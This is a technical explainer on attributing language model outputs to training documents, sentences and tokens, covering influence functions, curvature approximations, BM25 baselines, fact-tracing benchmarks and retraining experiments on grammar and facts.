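# How finely language model outputs can be attributed: documents, passages, sentences and tokens

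## What is attributed, to what, and in pieces of what size

Attribution is the task of finding the pieces of text that led a language model to produce a given output. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of writing (its training data) to predict how a text continues. The user gives it a prompt, which may be just a question or may include whole articles to work from. The output can draw on either the training data or the prompt. People usually trace an output to check a claim, find the source of a mistake, or credit the authors whose work the model used.

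In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington." They then searched the training data for texts that made the last two words more likely. One text they found was a passage about Thanksgiving that mentions Washington's proclamations of 1789 and 1795. No sentence in the printed excerpt is an obvious source for the fact, because the words "first President" do not occur there, though several sentences have "President" or "first" near Washington's name. Grosse and colleagues also coloured the passage by the influence of each token (a word or word fragment that a model reads and writes). The colour often falls on the token just before "George", because that is where the model had to predict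 "George". Attributing an output to a sentence or token rather than a whole document would save a reader more time, but it is harder to confirm.

Training data attribution estimates how much each piece of training text contributed to a model's output. Context attribution estimates the same for each piece of text in the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem of context attribution and lets a source be any subset of the prompt's tokens, such as a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word. Anyone can delete a sentence from a prompt and run the model again, but deleting a sentence from the training data changes nothing until someone retrains the model.

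### Causing a claim and supporting it

Suppose a prompt includes the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1998", and the model answers that the bridge opened in 1998. The sentence caused the false claim, since the model would have had no reason to write 1998 without it, but nothing in the prompt supports the claim. Contributive attribution identifies the text that caused the output, so it should return the sentence. Corroborative attribution identifies text that supports the output, whether or not it caused it, so it should return nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a misread fact of this kind to argue for contributive attribution, since a reader who sees the sentence can spot the error and correct it.

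Conversely, a sentence in the prompt might support a correct answer without affecting it if the model had already learned the bridge's history in training.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced the two terms in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, along with formal tests for both. They list three tests for corroboration: the source contains the output word for word, the output is a valid paraphrase of something in the source, or the output follows logically from the source. None of these depends on the model, so the same sources would support the same answer from a different model. The contributive test compares the model with a counterfactual one trained on everything except the source, so its result applies only to that model.

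That comparison can be based on probabilities or on meaning. Worledge and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" and the answer "3,475 kilometers". If the model without the source would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed to the content of the answer. If it would answer "3,475,000 meters", the source changed only the wording. Existing methods measure probabilities, which are easier to compute, but a change in probability can reflect a difference in content or in wording.

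### The size of the source and the size of the output

A unit is a piece of source text that receives one score. The query is the output, or part of the output, whose sources we want to find. The sizes of the unit and the query can be chosen independently. For example, we can attribute a single output token to whole documents, or a whole answer to individual source tokens.

The size of the query matters because one sentence can contain several claims. "Washington, who was born in Virginia, was the first president" may owe its first half to a biography and its second to a school textbook, and a single score per source for the whole sentence would mix them. Worledge and colleagues therefore let the query be any span of the output, marked by the positions of its first and last tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do the same for prompts. To attribute the tokens from $r_i$ to $r_j$ of a response,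 they measure

$$p(r_i,\dots,r_j \mid \text{prompt},\, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}),$$

the probability of that span given the prompt and everything the model has already written. The last part of the condition has a consequence for very short queries. Once a model has written "The first president was George", the token "Washington" is nearly certain whatever the sources were, and removing any one of them will hardly move it. The sources had their effect one token earlier.

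### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

The natural measure of a unit's contribution is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the query's probability when that unit is removed. Measuring it for context attribution takes one extra run of the model per unit, but training data attribution requires retraining the model once per unit. This is infeasible for a large model with millions of training texts, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

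The estimate rests on two quantities from ordinary training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text $z$ of tokens $z_1,\dots,z_T$ and parameters $\theta$ it is

$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta).$$

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters against the gradient.

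An influence function is a formula that estimates, from gradients and without retraining, the effect of giving a training unit slightly more or less weight. Statisticians devised it in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. For a training unit $z$ and a query $q$ it reads

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),$$

where $L(q,\theta)$ is the negative log-probability of the query.

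The right-hand factor, the training gradient, describes how the unit pulls on the parameters. The left-hand factor, the query gradient, describes which parameter changes would make the query more or less probable. Without the middle factor, the score would just measure how far the two gradients agree. The middle factor is the inverse of the curvature matrix $H$, which is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the total training loss. $H$ describes how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. One unit can barely shift the parameters in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the rest of the training data hold them in place, but the same pull moves them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

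For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the query gradient is (1, 1), text A's gradient is (1, 0) and text B's is (0, 1). Without the curvature matrix, both texts score 1. If the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, A scores 0.25 and B scores 2. In real models the matrix is too large to compute exactly, so every practical method approximates it. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats layers separately and factorises each layer's block of the matrix.

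A positive score means that giving the unit more weight in training would make the query more probable. Adding a weight $\epsilon$ to the unit $z$ in the training loss shifts the best parameters by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$. The loss on the query then changes by $-\epsilon\,\mathcal{I}(z,q)$, and its log-probability by $+\epsilon\,\mathcal{I}(z,q)$. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the formula and report the change in loss, so helpful texts get negative scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the positive form and notes the difference in sign.

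With $N$ training units, setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ corresponds to adding a second copy of the unit, and setting it to $-1/N$ corresponds to removing it. Because the estimate is linear, it predicts effects of the same size for both changes. But losing the only text that contains a fact is presumably a bigger change than gaining a second one, which is a reason for some caution even apart from any questions about neural networks.

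### What the formula approximates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. This holds for simple statistical models such as regularised logistic regression, and their influence scores match the results of real retraining well. A large neural network has many equally good minima, and its developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

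Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining begins from random parameters, while the formula describes a change that begins from the trained ones.
- Practitioners add a small constant to the curvature matrix so that it has an inverse (this is called damping), and the constant acts as a penalty on moving far.
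- Retraining a half-trained model also lets it go on learning from everything else, which has nothing to do with the missing unit.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software solves the resulting equations only approximately.

Across tasks that included image classification and language modelling, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. For most networks the last two were smaller by at least a factor of ten. Bae and colleagues concluded that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of something other than retraining. They named it the proximal Bregman response function, and it is easier to think of it as a local response. Starting from the trained parameters $\theta^s$, one looks for the parameters that minimise

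$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;+\; \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data ($D_i$ measures the change on text $i$). The second gives the unit $z$ its extra weight, and the third is the damping penalty, of strength $\lambda$. The influence formula for this objective has the same three factors as before, but with $H$ replaced by a closely related matrix that is always invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the damped formula gives the exact influence for this different objective.

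So a high score means that nudging the finished model towards the unit, while holding its other predictions roughly still, would make the query more probable. It does not mean that the model would have failed without the unit. A model that never saw the Thanksgiving passage would still have learned who the first president was from many other texts. The scores are mostly small, which is consistent with this. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means that one more copy of a text would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. In the eight queries whose scores they plot for large models, no text exceeded 1 and few exceeded 0.1. They tested how well their scores match the local response, but not how well the local response captures what happens in training.

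### Three ways to test a score

If researchers know which training texts contain a fact, they can check whether a method ranks those texts highly. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first such benchmark. They picked facts that a model did not yet know, trained it further on sentences expressing them, and kept those sentences as the answer key. The usual procedure, which *FASTTRACK* (2024) describes, is to take the $k$ highest-scoring texts and compute precision and recall. Precision is the share of those texts that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the answer key that is among those texts. If eight texts contain a fact and a method's top ten include four of them, precision is 40% and recall is 50%. Some papers use "recall" more loosely, for the share of facts with at least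 one correct text in the top ten.

The standard rival in these tests is BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. A common version of the weight for a word that occurs in $n$ of $C$ documents is

$$\log\left(\frac{C-n+0.5}{n+0.5}+1\right).$$

In a collection of a million documents, a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and a word found in a hundred has a weight of 9.2. BM25 does not use the model, so it cannot show what caused an output, but it is very good at retrieval. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages they had used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 ranked a passage containing the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar, their gradient-based method.

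BM25 leads partly because questions and source sentences about a fact tend to use the same names. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases the texts in its benchmark to break this overlap. The larger difficulty is that retrieval checks for text that supports a fact, while influence scores estimate which text caused the model's output. An answer key can also miss real causes. As Akyürek and colleagues note, a model could learn that Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying that he was born in Honolulu, but their key lists mostly literal statements.

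In removal-and-retraining tests, researchers delete the highest-scoring units, train the model again, and measure how far its performance falls. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, did this for facts that a small language model had learned in fine-tuning, a further round of training on a chosen set of texts. Removing the texts picked by their method, TRAK, lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's picks and only 12% for the texts in the answer key, which actually express the facts. BM25 had easily beaten TRAK on the retrieval test.

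This is the clearest evidence that the text that supports a model's statement can differ from the text that caused it, in training data as well as in prompts. Park and colleagues suggest that a model may combine two facts from different texts, or it may learn a pattern of language, so that a sentence about Bulgarians from Bulgaria helps it call a person from Korea a Korean. Chang and colleagues found similar cases. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. They think the model may have guessed the place from the name.

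Retraining a large model for each test takes too much compute, so Chang and colleagues instead trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the fact. TrackStar's passages raised that probability by 2.11 percentage points on average and BM25's by 0.83. Unlike Park and colleagues' experiment, this comparison somewhat favours gradient methods, because gradient scores roughly predict the effect of a single training step.

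Sindlinger and colleagues combine removal with retrieval. They train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without texts that have a certain property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the first model learns the construction, it must have learned it from the removed texts, and a good influence score should identify them.

The **linear datamodeling score** (LDS), introduced by Park and colleagues, tests all of a method's scores together, not only the highest. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. For each subset, they add up the scores of the units it contains, then use these sums to predict how the models will rank by the probability they assign to the query. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means the prediction is no better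 than chance. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the full data, and trained five models on each to average out the randomness of training. Because one test required 500 models, they ran it on image classifiers and a small text classifier. Jiao and colleagues consider the test infeasible beyond smaller language models.

Ablation of a prompt means removing chosen pieces of it and measuring how the output's probability changes. This requires no retraining, so both kinds of removal test take little compute for prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report the drop in probability after deleting the top-scoring pieces, and a linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well the attribution scores predict the effects of random deletions.

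### The size of the score and the size of the test

Each of these tests applies to units of a particular size, which can be larger than the smallest unit a method scores. TrackStar gives one score to each passage of up to 2,048 tokens. When Chang and colleagues check whether a passage contains a fact, they slide a three-sentence window along it and accept the passage if any window passes. A success shows that the method found the right passage, but is no evidence that it could have found the right sentence inside it.

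The gap is wider in the example of the first president. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores for whole training sequences against the local response, and for language models they did this at 810 million parameters. The colours on individual tokens come from dividing a sequence's score among its positions, and no one has checked that division in a comparable way. Grosse and colleagues warn that the share at one position is not exactly the influence of the token there, because the gradient at each position carries information from the rest of the sequence.

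## Treating each training sentence as a separate example

The most direct way to score a sentence is to make it a training example. Researchers split the corpus at sentence boundaries, compute a gradient for each sentence and use it in the influence formula. This avoids dividing a document's score among its parts. Researchers can also run removal tests on sentences, deleting them from the training set and leaving the rest unchanged.

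Treating each sentence as a separate example removes the context that came before it. The model then predicts each word from only the earlier words of the same sentence, rather than from everything before it in the document. In "She moved there in 1921", for example, the previous sentence is needed to identify the woman and the town. Scores for isolated sentences therefore fit best with a model that was also trained on sentences one at a time.

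### Tracing facts to sentences

FTRACE-TREx, Akyürek and colleagues' fact-tracing benchmark, was an early test of sentence-level attribution. Its sentences come from Wikipedia abstracts, and the existing T-REx dataset marks which facts each sentence expresses. For every fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues hid either the subject or the object and trained the model to fill the gap. One sentence can therefore produce several of the benchmark's 1.56 million or so training examples. Park and colleagues describe the training units as abstracts, but each example contains a single sentence. A sentence's score is the highest score among its masked versions, so both the scores and the answer key apply to sentences.

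The search was easier than a real one because, for each fact, the methods ranked only the correct sentences, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. Each fact scored 1 if the highest-ranked correct sentence came first, 0.5 if it came second, 0.33 if it came third, and so on. The main measure, mean reciprocal rank, was the average of these scores. BM25 reached 0.78. TracIn, a gradient method that adds up the agreement between two gradients at several points in training, reached 0.49 with snapshots of the model from fine-tuning and 0.62 with snapshots from the original training.

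This is odd, because the model was fine-tuned on the benchmark's sentences. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the cause is saturation. The model had already been trained on Wikipedia, and if it could predict a fact fairly well before fine-tuning, its loss on that fact is low and the gradient is close to zero, so a gradient method has little to detect. To test this, they invented facts about numbered entities, each with several spellings ("entity-4", "IV-entity"), so that the model could not have learned the facts beforehand and the wording overlapped less. On these facts, TracIn always ranked a correct sentence first, and 99.5% of its top ten were correct, compared with 52% for BM25. Gradient methods can evidently find the right sentences when the model could not have learned the fact elsewhere and the list of candidates is short.

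Chang and colleagues searched all 19.6 million sentences in the T-REx abstracts for 5,415 facts, instead of using a short list. On average, only 2.5 sentences state a given fact. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.001, from 0.401 with about 300 distractors. TrackStar did much better, placing a sentence that states the fact in its top ten for 49.6% of facts, but BM25 did so for 77.3%.

They then repeated their one-step training test with single sentences in place of web passages. The model had learned from web text, not from these sentences, so the scores estimate a sentence's effect if training continued with it. TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the fact by 0.90 percentage points on average, and BM25's raised it by 0.41. The sentences in the answer key, which state the fact, raised it by only 0.52.

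Saturation may again be part of the explanation, since a plain statement of a fact seems to have more effect when the model hasn't yet learned the fact. For facts the model already predicted correctly, TrackStar's sentences had about twice the effect of the answer key (0.69 points compared with 0.32). For facts the model got wrong, they had only 1.3 times the effect (1.42 compared with 1.10).

### Removing influential sentences and retraining

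Taking one extra training step is a lenient test of gradient scores. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test for grammar by deleting sentences and retraining from scratch. Earlier experiments had shown that a model can learn a grammatical construction even when its training data contain no example of it. The model must then learn from what linguists call indirect evidence, which is sentences that are informative about the construction without containing it. Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find those sentences.

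Their queries come from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. An example is "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" against the same sentence ending in "herself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence $x^+$ a higher probability than the ungrammatical sentence $x^-$. Accuracy jumps from wrong to right and so has no usable gradient. Dai and colleagues replaced it with a smooth loss on the margin $m$ between the two log-probabilities:

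$$m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-), \qquad L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The gradient of this loss weights each pair by $1/(1+e^{m})$. The weight is 0.5 when the model is undecided and below 0.01 when it gets the pair right by a margin of 5. The query therefore depends mostly on pairs for which the model's preference is still weak. Averaging over all the pairs for a construction gives each training sentence one score for that construction.

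They trained five models of about 67 million parameters each on 2,442,181 Wikipedia sentences, varying only the random starting values. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked every sentence using EK-FAC and set aside the sentences that hand-written rules identified as containing the construction (the direct evidence). From the rest, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained each model from the same starting values with the same data order. For comparison, they also removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies, and 60,000 sentences that BM25 picked for sharing words with the queries. The final test used different sentence pairs from those used to compute the scores.

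| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without BM25's sentences | Without influential sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement with plurals | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Determiner–noun agreement ("those horses") | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| Reflexives in sentences like "It's herself who…" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

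The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models, for five of the phenomena. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was largely specific to each phenomenon. Compared with the original models, removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those of another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3.

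The biggest drops are the hardest to interpret, because most of them come from phenomena that the models had barely learned. Guessing gives 50% on a pair, so a model that scores 6.3% is choosing the ungrammatical sentence nearly every time, which losing a rule would not explain by itself. Dai and colleagues concede that the removal may only shift preferences tied to the benchmark's sentence templates here. The fall from about 94% to 86% on determiner–noun agreement is smaller but better evidence.

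They also removed 60,000 random sentences that do contain the construction, for the five phenomena that had enough of them. Accuracy fell less than when they removed the influential indirect sentences (for the passive, to 84.0% instead of 80.8%). But this compares the highest-ranked indirect sentences with a random sample, so it does not show that sentences containing a construction matter less for learning it.

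Most of the top-ranked sentences did not contain the construction. In the full, unfiltered ranking, direct evidence made up a median of 5.7% of the top 60,000 sentences and never more than 34.1%. These shares are low partly because some constructions are rare. For the pairs about "themselves" and "herself", the rules match only about 0.01% of the corpus, or a few hundred sentences, which is too few to fill even 1% of the 60,000 places. The top 100 gives a fairer comparison. Direct evidence was the majority there for four phenomena and the minority for eleven, and it reached 90% for sentences such as "There aren't many lights".

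The rules also classify some sentences as "indirect" even though they contain the construction being tested. One influential sentence for determiner–noun agreement was "It is not positioned to compete with those products." It counts as indirect because the rule covers only nouns that occur in the benchmark. Another example is closer to what a linguist would mean by "indirect". The reflexive pairs have a relative clause inside the subject, and one influential sentence for them was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The reflexive has to agree with the subject there too, but the subject contains a prepositional phrase instead of a relative clause.

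This kind of partial resemblance was common. Where the comparison was possible, the influential sentences satisfied the structural parts of the rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. In vocabulary, they were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the queries as the random sentences were.

### Recovering a known set of sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues ran their combined removal and retrieval test on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They paired each model with a counterpart trained without the sentences that had the relevant property, and kept only the queries that the full model got right and its counterpart got wrong.

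They scored about 5 million sentences per test and ranked them by their influence on the right member of a pair minus their influence on the wrong one. The subtraction cancels much of what the two members have in common. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that had the property. GradSim compares gradients without a curvature matrix, and K-FAC is a simpler relative of EK-FAC.

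| Construction | Queries | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("There are few cars") | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words that need a negation or similar context ("not … anymore") | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best influence method on the questions, and did worse elsewhere. Its perfect score is due largely to the test's design. The members of a reflexive pair differ only in a word such as "himself", so the contrast makes BM25 search for that word, and the answer key for reflexives consists of sentences containing such words. K-FAC often returned sentences with related grammar instead. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but its pronoun agrees with the subject.

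The answer keys are also imperfect. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked a hand-labelled sample, only 62% of the sentences that their filter marked as having the question construction really had it. They also trained only one model per condition, so nobody knows how much the percentages would change with a different random start.

The contrast requires a known wrong answer to subtract, which someone tracing an ordinary output usually doesn't have. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked considerably worse for the reflexives and the negation-dependent words.

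Facts were harder to attribute than grammar. A fact was a relation between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and a sentence counted as a hit if it named both. The best method reached 35% in a corpus of openly licensed text and 26% in Wikipedia. BM25 did worse. Contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves it searching for "France", which appears in many sentences that never mention Paris.

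For the Wikipedia model, they sorted K-FAC's top ten sentences by what they mentioned. Only 19% named both entities, and 66% named just one.

### Why very short sentences rank highly

In those results, 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, though most of these named one of the right entities, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, in which the method divides each gradient by its length as a vector.

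The gradient of a text is the sum of the gradients at its tokens, so long texts tend to have large gradients and, without normalisation, can score highly on almost any query. Chang and colleagues searched web passages with a simplified version of TrackStar. It found a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 1.5% of facts without normalisation and 39.3% with it. The unnormalised results were often long, irrelevant passages.

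For sentences, the correction can go too far. Suppose that every token contributes a gradient of length 1, that these gradients all point in unrelated directions, and that only the token naming the city points in the direction of the query. Any sentence that names the city once then has a raw score of 1. A sentence of $n$ tokens has a gradient of length $\sqrt{n}$, so its normalised score is $1/\sqrt{n}$. A four-token date line therefore scores 0.5, while a sentence of 25 tokens, about the average in the Wikipedia corpus, scores 0.2. Real token gradients are not unrelated in this way, but normalising still tends to favour short sentences.

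The normalised score also has a different meaning. In the form that Dai and colleagues use, it is

$$r(z,q) = \frac{\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta)^{\top} B\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)^{\top} B\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}},$$

where $B$ approximates the inverse of the curvature matrix. The numerator is the ordinary influence of the sentence $z$ on the query $q$, and the denominator measures how strongly the sentence affects the model overall. A high score therefore means that a large part of the sentence's effect falls on the query. It does not mean that the effect is large. "Buenos Aires, October 23." may be a very pure example of a text about Buenos Aires and still have contributed next to nothing to what the model knows about the city. If someone wants to estimate the leave-one-out effect, say to divide credit among authors, the ordinary score is closer to the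 mark despite its noise.

The same bias could also affect Dai and colleagues' ranking, but that bias cannot explain their main result, because removing random sentences of almost exactly the same lengths did much less damage than removing the influential ones.

### Sentences that influence a fact without stating it

When a sentence ranks highly for a fact it doesn't state, the method may be wrong, or the model may have learned from that sentence. Chang and colleagues found several ways the influence could be real. A model's answer depends partly on how common the answer is in general, and 62% of TrackStar's top web passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Some passages supply a step in an inference. For the claim that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other passages look like noise. For the claim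 that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertises a podcast about comics and films.

Sindlinger and colleagues probably undercount real causes when they score facts. In earlier retraining experiments, deleting the sentences that name both entities suppressed a fact only partially. They therefore also deleted sentences that name just one of the entities, unless that entity occurs in 30,000 sentences or more. When the retrained model then failed on a fact, the loss of either kind of sentence could have been the cause. Yet they count a sentence that names only one entity as a miss, so some of the 66% may be sentences that taught the model the answer.

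To test whether influential sentences that do not state a fact matter as a group, one can delete them, keep the influential sentences that do state it, and retrain. Dai and colleagues ran the equivalent test for grammar and found that sentences without the construction mattered for all 15 phenomena. The nearest result for facts is a fine-tuning experiment by Park and colleagues, in which removing the texts TRAK ranked highest did more damage than removing the texts that state the facts. These results make it hard to dismiss sentences that do not state the fact as errors in general. They do not show that any particular one matters, and a top rank can be meaningless, as it was for the podcast advertisement.

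Dai and colleagues suggest that grammar is better than factual knowledge for developing these methods, because linguists already have theories about which sentences should help a learner. Researchers can check a surprising sentence about reflexives against such a theory, but they have no comparable theory for judging whether a passage about another man named Alemayehu should affect a prediction of where Alemayehu Shumye died.

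The proportion of top sentences that don't state the fact also depends on the model. TrackStar's top sentences stated the fact more often as Chang and colleagues' models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model was trained on more data. The small models in the retraining experiments may therefore depend on indirect sentences more than a large model would.

### Groups of sentences and single sentences

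All the retraining evidence for sentence scores concerns groups of sentences. The smallest group that Dai and colleagues removed had 20,000 sentences, and they tried this for only two phenomena. For determiner–noun agreement, removing 20,000 sentences lowered performance by 5.4 points more than removing random sentences did, compared with 8.6 points for 60,000. The top-scoring third of the larger group thus accounted for more than half of the effect, which suggests that the order within the group carries some information. But thousands of those 20,000 sentences could still have had no effect. Dai and colleagues also caution that the scores do not predict how large the effect of a removal will be.

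Even this required retraining 270 models of 67 million parameters each. Including the reference models, it took about 5,700 hours on high-end graphics processors. Chang and colleagues' one-step test uses one sentence at a time in a much larger model, but it adds the sentence at the end of training instead of taking one away, and they report averages over the top ten sentences for thousands of facts. If a method ranks a sentence first, these experiments give some reason to think that similar sentences helped the model. They don't establish whether that particular sentence did, and so small an effect is difficult to detect.

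Dai and colleagues trained on shuffled single sentences, so each sentence they scored was one training example. Chang and colleagues trained their model on web passages, in which most sentences have earlier sentences as context, so the gradient of a sentence on its own differs from what the sentence contributed as part of its passage.

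## Dividing a document's influence among its tokens and sentences

Researchers can keep each sentence in context by scoring the whole document and then dividing the score among its parts. Grosse and colleagues compute one influence score for each 512-token training sequence and split it among the token positions. The parts add up exactly to the whole, but the score of a single part is harder to interpret.

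### How the score splits

The models are transformers, which apply the same weights at every token position. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Grosse and colleagues compute influence only through the feed-forward weights, which make up most of the model, and treat the other parameters as fixed.

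Take one feed-forward weight matrix $W$. At position $t$ it receives a list of numbers $a_t$, the input activation, and turns it into the output $Wa_t$. The output gradient $b_t$ lists how fast the document's loss changes as each number in that output increases. By the chain rule, the position contributes the outer product $b_t a_t^{\top}$ to the gradient of $W$. This is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$th number in $b_t$ times the $j$th number in $a_t$. Because the model uses $W$ at every position, the document's gradient is a sum:

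$$\nabla_W L(z,\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t\, a_t^{\top}.$$

The other two factors in the influence formula, the query gradient and the inverse curvature matrix, are the same for every document. Multiplying them gives a matrix $P$ of the same shape as $W$. The document's influence through $W$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $P$ and in the document's gradient, which simplifies to

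$$\mathcal{I}_W(z,q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t^{\top} P\, a_t.$$

Each term is the token-wise score at one position for one weight matrix. EK-FAC treats the layers separately, so the full token-wise score is the sum of these terms over all the weight matrices. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight matrix with two rows and two columns, and a document has four tokens. Tokens 1 and 2 form one sentence, and tokens 3 and 4 form another. Let

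$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Token | Input activation $a$ | Output gradient $b$ | Score $b^{\top}Pa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, −0.2) | −0.4 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | (0.05, 0) | 0.1 |

For token 2, $Pa$ is (1, 2), and its dot product with (0, 0.5) is 1.0. The opening sentence scores 1.1 and the closing sentence scores −0.3, so the document scores 0.8. Adding the four outer products before multiplying gives the same total. Their sum has 0.2 and 0.3 on its diagonal, and $0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$.

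### Why a part's score is not the effect of deleting it

Deleting the closing sentence would remove its negative score, which alone would raise the document's influence from 0.8 to 1.1, but it would also change the scores of the remaining tokens. The output gradient at token 2 reflects the loss on everything the model predicts from that point on, including the words of the closing sentence. Suppose those words account for 0.2 of the gradient's 0.5. Without them, the gradient is (0, 0.3) and token 2 scores 0.6. The document's influence therefore falls to 0.7, so the closing sentence was raising it despite having a negative score.

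The input activation at each position also depends on all the text before it, because attention carries information forward from that text. In a passage about a woman and a town that ends "She moved there in 1921", the activation just before "1921" can encode the town's name. Deleting the sentence that names the town would change that activation, and therefore the score, even though the words at that point stay the same.

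Grosse and colleagues give the example of a model whose attention gathers information at punctuation marks. A full stop could then have a high score, even though removing it would matter less than removing the words whose information it gathered. Some models do gather information at punctuation marks. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that commas and full stops can matter as much for a sentiment task as the phrases before them, and sometimes more.

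How common this is depends on the model. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer simple logic questions, then replaced the activations at the first full stop of one prompt with those from another. In one case, they gave the full stop after "Dave is nice" the activations from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben was purple. In a DeepSeek model, about 60% of answers matched the sentence that the new activations came from when the swap was at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap hardly affected Gemma.

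If a full stop collects only the content of its own sentence, adding up the scores of all the tokens in that sentence assigns the influence to the right sentence. Sentence totals are therefore probably more reliable than the scores of single tokens, although information still passes between sentences. Grosse and colleagues similarly consider their maps useful for roughly locating influence at the level of sentences or paragraphs.

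The maps are also shifted by one position, so in "President George Washington" the colour for "George" falls on "President". For a whole sentence, the shift matters only at the edges. If the influential word opens a sentence, as in "Washington took office in 1789", the model predicts it from the full stop of the previous sentence, so its score goes to that sentence. Moving every score one place to the right would correct this case, but it would not undo the mixing, because the update at "President" also includes whatever helps the model predict later words.

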